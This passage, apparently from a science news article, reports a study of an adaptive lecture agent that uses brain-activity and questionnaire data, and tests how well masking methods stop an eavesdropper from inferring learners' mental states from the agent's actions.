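Taherisadr and colleagues also tested the method with 15 real participants, aged 20 to 30, who watched science lectures on a laptop or in virtual reality. The agent used a brain-activity headset and a questionnaire to judge whether each person was alert, tired or dizzy, which gave eight possible states. It could offer a break, switch virtual reality on or off, change the content or do nothing, and its reward came from quiz scores. An eavesdropper who saw only the agent's actions could try to infer the participant's mental state.

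With the adaptive penalty, the eavesdropper identified the state correctly 44% of the time on average, and quiz performance fell by 15%. With random masking, the eavesdropper's accuracy stayed at 60% or more, even when quiz performance fell by 60%. But the researchers estimated most of the masking results from recorded data instead of repeating the lessons. Each lecture also had only about five ten-minute stages, so there were few observations for estimating how eight states relate to five actions.

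The limits ranged from 0.89 to 1.16 bits. The eavesdropper was right 36% of the time about the participant with the highest limit and 49% about the one with the lowest, although a higher limit would suggest that someone is easier to read. One possible explanation is that some people moved between more states, which allows more mutual information but also makes any single guess harder. If so, a limit in bits is a poor guide to how exposed someone is, and participants deciding whether to accept the system would learn more from the eavesdropper's accuracy.
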